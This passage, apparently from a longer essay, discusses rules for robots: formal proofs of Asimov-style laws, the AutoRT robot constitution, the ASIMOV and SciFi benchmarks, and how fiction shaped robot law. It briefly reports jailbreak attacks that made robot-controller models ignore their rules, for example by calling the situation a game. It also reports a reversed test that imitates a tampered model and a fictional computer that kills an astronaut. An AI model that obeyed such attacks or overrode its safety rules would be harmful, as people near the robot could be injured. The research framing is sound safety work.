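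This proof partly rebuts Lem's argument that nobody could guarantee laws like Asimov's, but it covers only the comparison between options. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an option is safe, the governor will apply the laws perfectly and still send the robot to the wrong place. Dennis and Fisher add that the proof does not show whether people would want these laws.

Translating a principle into logic can also change its effect without anyone noticing. Dennis and Fisher wrote a program for a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people if a fire broke out at night. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. They valued people's safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity. People could not find their way out in the dark, so the lights were a means of saving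 them. But the lights also counted as a bad consequence, so the program did not evacuate the house, even though the total value of evacuating was +9.

The researchers had not expected this, and the team that built the system could not agree on how to correct it. They doubt that the people who commission such a system would notice the error either, since each line of the program looks reasonable. A person who read "get everyone out if there is a fire" would do so regardless of the electricity bill.

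### How a robot constitution works

When roboticists were asked in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots, they objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes this answer and argues that language models have made it outdated. A programmer in 2009 would have needed a definition of harm that covered a soft toy on a hot stove, peanuts for a guest with an allergy, and countless other cases. A language model has learned from text how people use the word "harm" and what happens to soft toys on stoves, so it can often judge a case that nobody listed. A vision-language model, which also accepts images, can do the same with images from a robot's camera.

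Language models have greatly improved understanding and reasoning, but obedience, which Edwards had also doubted, is less certain.

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind tried out a robot constitution in a system that collected training data. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) report that 53 one-armed robots on wheels made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings over seven months. The system proposed the robots' tasks itself, so it needed rules about which ones to avoid.

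The constitution starts with an altered version of the Three Laws. The First Law no longer mentions inaction, because the robots could do only a limited number of things. Self-protection ranks above obedience, because people were likely to request tasks that would damage the robots. This ranking solves Clarke's problem of the passer-by who orders an expensive robot to destroy itself. Further rules forbid tasks that involve people, animals, or sharp or electrical objects. The remaining rules cover the robot's physical limits. It has only one arm and should not lift anything heavier than a book.

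The system applies these rules in four steps:

1. The robot drives to a place such as a kitchen counter, where a vision-language model describes the scene and lists the objects in it.
2. A language model reads the description and the constitution, and proposes a list of tasks.
3. A language model checks each proposal against the constitution and against what the robot can do. It either assigns the task to a control program or a human operator, or rejects it and gives a reason.
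4. The system picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot or the operator attempts it.

The researchers included sample answers in the instructions for the check. In these, "close drawer" is sent to a control program, "pick person" is refused under the rule against harming people, and "peel the banana" is refused because it takes two arms.

The check is necessary because the model sometimes proposes forbidden tasks even when given the rules. In a sample of 259 proposals, Ahn and colleagues judged 31 to be unsafe or impossible, and the check rejected only 17 of them. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 it missed were all meant for human operators, who refused to carry them out.

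The rules made a much larger difference when the researchers deliberately asked for unsuitable tasks. They set up five scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals, and told the model to propose tasks like "pick pen and poke person". The check caught 4 of 36 unsuitable proposals without the constitution and 34 of 36 with it. The sample is small, but the two checks differed only in the text of the rules.

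These rules suit a robot that tidies offices, but they would be useless for Louis because a robot that may not attempt tasks involving people cannot help him up. A care robot needs rules about how to touch people and when to leave them alone, which are much harder to write than a ban.

### Rules from photographs, hospital records and fiction

Ahn and colleagues wrote their constitution by hand, so it covered only the dangers they had thought of. Sermanet, who had also worked on AutoRT, led a team that used AI models to produce rules from examples. The team took pictures of ordinary homes and offices and had a model suggest changes that would make the scenes dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator made the changes. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for each scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule forbids the robot to point a running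 chainsaw at any living being.

A model also searched for situations in which a rule would give a bad result, and amended the rule to handle them. For example, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot surgeon from saving a patient, because surgery injures the body. The amended version lets the robot minimise harm.

The same work produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of test questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. Some questions come from the altered pictures, some from American hospital injury records, and some from invented dilemmas. Most of the collection's more than 2.9 million instructions are material for generating rules. The scoring set has 2,273 instructions, of which people labelled only 1,140.

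*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) took its questions from fiction. The researchers asked a language model to recall moments in 824 films, television series, novels and science books when a robot or AI made an important decision. The model described each situation, what the machine did, and what else it could have done. In one question based on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a computer that has killed one astronaut must decide whether to let the other back into the ship.

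This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. Three people labelled the answers to 51 test questions from six works, including *R.U.R.* and "Runaround". The main results use only the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The machines' decisions in the original stories matched the labels 21.2% of the time.

Both teams tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in two ways. In the normal test, the model judged each instruction or answer. In the reversed test, the researchers told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution if it had one. This imitates a model that somebody has tampered with. The table shows how often the model agreed with people.

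| Rules given to the model | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, reversed | SciFi, normal | SciFi, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once by a model | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Generated constitution with the best average | 87.7% | 80.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

On the ASIMOV benchmark, the best generated constitution raised the model's score on the normal test by only about four percentage points. Sermanet and colleagues emphasise a score of 84.3%, but this is the average of that constitution's normal and reversed scores, so it should not be compared with the 83.6% the model scored on the normal test without rules. The Three Laws also did surprisingly well, and amending them lowered their score.

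The questions partly explain the large improvements in the reversed tests. The researchers asked a model with a constitution whether an instruction violated the rules, but asked a model without one whether the instruction was desirable, just after telling it to reverse its idea of what is desirable. Both teams acknowledge that this put the model without rules at a disadvantage.

Longer constitutions generally held up better in the reversed tests, because a specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" requires no judgement about good and bad. But the constitution that scored best on the ASIMOV benchmark has almost 300,000 characters, about as many as a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people review a constitution before using it, and admit that this one is too long for that. Its length would also slow the robot down. A version with about 12,500 characters averaged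 82.3%, only two points less than the best one.

The highest score on SciFi-Benchmark was 95.8%, which means the model agreed with people on 181 of 189 answers. Without rules, it agreed on 150. Sermanet and colleagues credit the improvement to generated constitutions, but the model achieved this score with Asimov's laws after one automatic amendment. With the same amended laws, it scored below 50% in the reversed test.

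It is also an easy test in several respects. The model that answered the questions had written them from memory and already knew the stories. It sometimes misremembered them, giving the computer in *The Terminator* the wrong motive for starting a nuclear war. Most people could judge without a constitution that a nuclear strike on cities is undesirable. The fictional machines scored 21.2% mostly because stories need something to go wrong.

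Dropping the answers people disagreed on also removed the cases where a constitution would be most useful. The focus groups that discussed Louis disagreed about when his robot should step in, so a benchmark of this kind would probably leave his case out. Sermanet and colleagues expect a factory and a hospital to need different rules, and do not propose one constitution for everybody. One of their generated rules forbids a robot to touch door handles without adult supervision. They would delete that rule in most places but might keep it in a clinic.

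A model can also apply a sensible rule badly. In a live demonstration, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes.

### Why robots still need a stop button

Both benchmarks measure whether a model can recognise a bad action on a list, not whether it would avoid that action while doing a job. Sermanet and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their results make unlikely the famous scenario in which a powerful AI, told to make as many paperclips as possible, turns the whole world into them. They argue that a machine with such broad abilities would understand that nobody wanted this. It probably would, but understanding what people want doesn't guarantee that a machine will act accordingly.

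Ahn and colleagues warn that putting a rule in a model's instructions does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Some unsafe tasks still got past AutoRT's check, so they conclude that people must supervise the robots to some degree.

People can also trick a model into ignoring its rules, for example by telling it the situation is only a game. Sermanet and colleagues cite experiments in which such attacks succeeded against every model tested as a robot's controller. They propose a separate "safety brain" that would check each instruction before it reached the robot's body. They have not built the whole system, but they tried the check on seven dangerous driving commands. A second model caught five without a constitution and all seven with the best constitutions.

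Seven cases are too few to rely on, and no such check can work without trustworthy information. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot ordered to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. Like the robot that serves poisoned milk in *The Naked Sun*, it could follow its rules perfectly and still kill someone.

Even when the model makes the right decision, the robot may carry it out badly, and its arm could hit somebody. AutoRT's constitution applies to a sentence such as "pick up the cup", while a separate program moves the arm. The most advanced program used for this succeeded in fewer than 5% of its attempts, because the offices differed so much from the places where it was trained.

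For these reasons, Ahn and colleagues also used protections that do not depend on language. Every robot stopped moving if the force on its joints exceeded a limit. Each also had a physical button that disengaged it immediately. At least one person had to keep all the robots in sight unless a barrier surrounded them. Staff also removed objects that a robot could not handle safely, although the constitution already required the model to avoid them.

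A force limit works whether the model misread the rule, mistook a hand for a toy, or followed an attacker's instructions. Suppose a constitution misses 2 of 36 dangerous tasks, as in AutoRT's hardest test, and a force limit makes nine out of ten of the remaining tasks harmless. The proportion that still causes harm is

2/36 × 1/10 ≈ 0.6%

This calculation assumes that the two protections fail independently. The assumption is reasonable for a force sensor, which does not use the camera or read any text. It is riskier for a second language model, which may receive the same image and make the same mistake.

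Some of AutoRT's protections would be hard to use in a home, where nobody watches the robot all day or clears away the knives before it starts work. A robot that lifts people needs a higher force limit than one that picks up cups, so its limit would prevent fewer injuries. A force limit also wouldn't prevent harm that takes little or no force, such as handing peanuts to a guest with an allergy or leaving Louis on the floor.

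## Did fiction help or mislead the people who write the rules?

People who write rules for robots still draw on fiction. Ahn and colleagues began their robot constitution with an altered version of the Three Laws, and Sermanet and colleagues took test questions from films and novels. Winfield, who helped write the British principles, called robotics "a science born out of fiction". He thought this was a blessing because fiction gives roboticists inspiration and thought experiments, but also a curse because most people get their expectations of robots from it.

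Fiction may have given rule-writers their questions, shaped what the public expects of robots, or distorted the rules themselves. Each claim could be true without the others, and the quality of the evidence for them varies a good deal.

### Where the questions came from

Some of the clearest figures come from research on whether AI deserves moral consideration. Harris started with 294 publications that an earlier review had found by keyword search. He obtained the full text of 270 and searched those for well-known works and authors.

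| Search term | Share of the 270 | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| "Science fiction" | 37.4% | 101 |
| Asimov | 26.3% | 71 |
| Frankenstein | 11.1% | 30 |
| "Star Trek" | 8.5% | 23 |
| R.U.R. | 7.0% | 19 |
| Terminator | 6.7% | 18 |

Nobody checked the results by hand, and such a search can't distinguish a paper that analyses the Three Laws from one that has Asimov's name in a footnote. The figure for Frankenstein may be too high, because Lehman-Wilzig called his 1981 paper on robots and the law "Frankenstein unbound", and a publication that merely cites it would probably count.

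The subject also encourages references to fiction. No robot is known to have feelings, so anyone who needs an example of one that does has to invent or borrow it. Harris notes that Putnam in 1964 and Lehman-Wilzig in 1981 both presented their arguments against a background of science fiction.

Researchers who design and test computer systems mention fiction much less often. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers. Only 83 (1.4%) contained "science fiction" or one of five variants. In 31 of these the mention was trivial, such as when people in a study listed the genres they liked. Of the remaining 52, 21 named a particular work or author, and ten dealt with AI or how people interact with robots. If trivial mentions were equally common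 in Harris's sample, about 63 of his 101 publications would refer to fiction more than trivially, which is still 23% of the total.

The CHI papers use stories in very different ways. One team developed a technique for folding the space on a screen and credited the idea to Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. Another used a line of HAL's as the title of a paper about conflict between people and artificial agents, perhaps simply because it made a good title. That paper also mentions Asimov's Second Law.

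Counts of this kind can also be too low. A search for "science fiction" misses a paper that mentions only the Terminator, and Jordan and colleagues suspect that fiction inspires far more research than the references show. Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues write in *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* that hardly anyone had examined how computer scientists use fictional robots. DeFalco reports in *Reading Robots* that designers frequently name *Star Wars*, Asimov's novels and Pixar films as inspirations for how their robots look and behave. But a designer who copies a film robot's appearance has not necessarily taken any rules from the film.

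### A cheap way to test a rule

Fiction writers probably helped rule-writers most by testing rules before anyone had a machine to try them on. Asimov found the gap in a shortened First Law by writing a magazine story in 1947, whereas factory engineers learned from a worker's death that people climb over safety barriers.

Fiction can reveal loopholes in a rule for robots, but it cannot certify that a robot is safe. If an engineer claims that a rule will always keep people safe, one plausible story in which it fails is enough to refute the claim, even though the events never happened. A story in which the rule succeeds proves nothing, because the author decided how it would end.

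Sawyer wrote in 2007 that science fiction may be a guide to which laws, if any, people should impose on robots. But writers choose dangers that make good plots, and a maintenance worker crushed by a mindless arm or a company that keeps a customer's video for too long offers little plot. An engineer who took her list of hazards from novels would have put rebellion near the top and might have left out the safety switch on the gate around a robot.

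### What the public expects

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops on the stories people tell about AI. More than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others took part. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the best-known stories in the English-speaking West tend to give AI a human body and to predict either paradise or disaster.

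Both habits have practical reasons. Films need actors, and viewers sympathise easily with a robot played by a human. A perfect world is hard to make exciting, and studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. British news outlets often illustrate articles on AI safety with a picture of the Terminator, which is familiar and quick to find.

Popular fictional robots differ between countries. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), a news release, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat who is a friend to humans in Japanese fiction. This difference might help explain why the Fukuoka declaration of 2004 called robots partners, while the organisers of the British retreat worried about a public backlash. But there was also a commercial reason to describe robots warmly in Fukuoka.

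Surveys show what people think more reliably than why they think it. For *Scary Robots*, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a representative sample of the British public. They found that 42% could give a plausible definition of AI and that 25% thought it meant robots. They also presented eight common predictions about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, both hopeful, caused more excitement than concern: that AI would make life easier and that it would make life longer.

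Jordan and colleagues describe a study of 22 people who attended a match between a human and a computer at the board game Go. When the researchers asked what the term AI suggested to them, most talked about films, including *The Terminator*, *2001* and *The Matrix*. But they may have mentioned films only because the interviewer would recognise them. To find out whether films cause anxiety about AI, researchers would have to compare similar people who had and had not watched them, or question the same people before and after watching.

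The Royal Society's workshops also considered why people had opposed genetically modified food. Safety was one concern, but people also asked who controlled the technology and who would profit from it, and those questions did not depend on fiction. The organisers of the British retreat feared that robots would meet the same opposition. If people mainly worry about corporate power, telling them that robots are only tools does little good, because they will want to know whose tools they are. Respondents to the *Scary Robots* survey felt that they had no control over how AI develops, and some blamed the power of companies or governments.

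According to the New Statesman, roboticists all say that science fiction has done them no favours, because it makes people think robots are far more capable than they are. In Texas A&M Engineering's *Bringing fact to fantasy* (2019), Robin Murphy, who rewrote the Three Laws with David Woods, says fiction writers wrongly assume that robots learn as easily as people do and that a robot that learns will become conscious. Overestimating a robot can be dangerous. If Louis's family expects his robot to learn from a single fall how to tell when he needs help, they may leave him alone with it too soon.

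Despite her criticism, Murphy sees value in fiction. In her articles for the journal *Science Robotics*, she usually looks for a topic's first appearance in science fiction and explains what the writers got right.

The Royal Society's participants thought that mistaken expectations could also lead to bad regulation. A government that believes the hopeful stories may leave an industry alone for too long, while one that believes the frightening stories may stifle it or spend years regulating something that needs no regulation. But exaggerated fear can also lead to sensible rules. Some participants thought fear had partly helped nuclear power by making people in the industry take safety seriously. These are experts' opinions from workshops, and the Royal Society says its report is not a systematic review.

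### Robots in legal writing

A more specific criticism is that much legal scholarship on robots resembles mainstream science fiction in its anxiety about the future of humanity, its picture of a robot as a single machine with a body, and its strict separation of robots from people. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, for instance, wrote in 2019 that robots "infiltrate deeper into our public spaces" every week. Many legal scholars define a robot as a physical object, and their usual examples are cars and drones. On this view, they inherited the picture from Čapek and Asimov through film and television, and it keeps them from seeing systems that are spread over many places or that combine people with machines.

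Louis's robot could easily be such a system. Its arm and camera are in his home, but the language model that interprets his orders might run on a company's server, and a daughter-in-law might change the settings from her phone. One update could alter every robot of the same model overnight. A law that gives Louis the right to switch off "the robot" would let him stop the arm, but the server may still hold yesterday's video. It can be just as hard to say where the person ends, because a courier who cycles wherever an app sends him is partly using a machine and partly working as a component of it.

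The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) similarly contrasts the human-like AI of popular stories with real systems, which may help doctors find breast cancer or emergency services respond to floods.

The description of the legal literature is fairly convincing, though some scholars do include software without a body. The explanation is weaker, because lawyers have their own reasons to picture a separate machine. A court needs a defendant, and a car that hits someone is easier to present in court than a network. ISO's definition also requires a robot to move or manipulate something, but a standards committee could easily write that without drawing on Asimov.

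Fiction also contains many machines that are not confined to one body. A single brain controls all of Williamson's humanoids. The Royal Society lists E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", in which humanity depends on one vast system until it fails, and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent distributed AIs govern society. If lawyers took their picture from fiction, they used a narrow selection of it.

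The problem also seems to affect scholarship more than legislation. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product, and its AI Act applies to AI whether or not it is in a robot. China is planning a standard only for humanoids, but Chinese companies are selling them, so the officials' interest in humanoids need not come from fiction.

### The robot as a figure of speech in court

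Calo (2016), in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, studied what American judges mean by "robot" in cases that don't involve real robots. He searched a legal database for the word in headnotes, which are short summaries of court decisions. Calo calls this method imperfect because lawyers, not judges, write the headnotes. He found that judges almost always used "robot" to mean something that looks like a person but has no discretion.

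In a 1973 murder case, the Supreme Court of Alabama rejected a complaint about a judge's facial expressions because he was "a human being, not an automaton or a robot". Other courts have distrusted witnesses who testified robotically, often in immigration cases, where the witness may have been speaking a foreign language. In a 1950 case from Missouri, a girl who did not know how to drive crashed a Jeep while following a boy's directions. The court did not hold her responsible, reasoning that the boy was really the driver because she had turned whenever he told her to, like a robot.

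The judges' idea of a robot is almost the opposite of the Terminator, which frightens people because nobody can talk it out of its aims. It is closer to Čapek's Robots before their revolt. It also fits a factory arm quite well, so the judges may not have taken it from fiction.

Calo thinks the picture was accurate for most of the real robots courts had dealt with. For example, Maryland taxed food served with a performance, and in 1987 a court there had to decide whether the mechanical singing puppets in a chain of children's restaurants were performing. The court held that a pre-programmed robot has no skill and cannot perform.

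He worries about machines that act in ways their programmers did not foresee. Suppose a car that is experimenting with ways to save energy starts its engine in a closed garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill its owner. A criminal court would generally look for someone who intended harm, and a civil court for someone who could have foreseen this kind of harm. There may be no such person. A judge who assumes that robots only follow instructions will keep looking for whoever gave the instruction, and may blame the wrong person.

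Judges who made this mistake would expect too little of robots, whereas roboticists complain that the public expects too much, so it is difficult to blame the same films for both errors.

Calo also describes an experiment suggesting that figures of speech can affect policy. In 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave 485 people a description of crime in an imaginary city. When participants read that crime was a virus, 56% of their recommendations were for more enforcement and the rest for social reform. When they read that it was a wild beast, 74% were for enforcement. This is better evidence of cause than any count of citations, because the researchers changed the metaphor themselves. However, the experiment concerned crime, and participants reacted to a short text, while a committee may argue over a rule for months. Later experiments of this kind have had mixed results.

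One of Calo's examples from privacy law suggests that a misleading story can be replaced with a better one. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that George Orwell's Big Brother has dominated American thinking about privacy. The comparison suits deliberate surveillance, but not the databases in which institutions collect and process personal information. Solove prefers Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero faces a secret court that he does not understand. A lawyer with Orwell in mind might ask who is watching Louis through his robot, while Kafka would lead her to ask whether an insurer could use the robot's records to refuse him cover without telling him why.

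### Influence or coincidence?

*Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (Jordan, 2018) reports that most evidence of fiction's influence on computing is anecdotal and does not clearly show how a story contributed to a specific project. Fiction's influence on rules for robots is similarly hard to establish. The European Parliament named Frankenstein's monster and the golem in its 2017 resolution, but it could have derived the idea of an "electronic person" from company law alone. Officials may mention a famous monster only because readers will recognize it.

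A resemblance without a citation is even weaker evidence of influence. In Lyuben Dilov's 1974 Bulgarian novel, robots had to reveal that they were robots, and European and Chinese officials now require something similar. They may have taken the idea from the novel, but anyone who dislikes deceptive products could have thought of the same rule. Ideas also travel from science to fiction. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky advised the makers of *2001*, so an engineer who seems to be borrowing from HAL may be working on a problem that Kubrick took from AI research.

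The best evidence that fiction influenced the British rules comes from people who attended the retreat where they were written. Bryson says that the first three rules were corrections of Asimov's laws. According to Elektor, the participants thought that fiction and the media had made robots seem like an independent species that can help or harm people, so they addressed their rules to humans. Fiction clearly affected what they wrote, although they were arguing against it. We cannot tell from their accounts what they would have written without Asimov's stories. British law already held manufacturers responsible for dangerous products, so they might have addressed the same people even if there had been no famous laws to correct.
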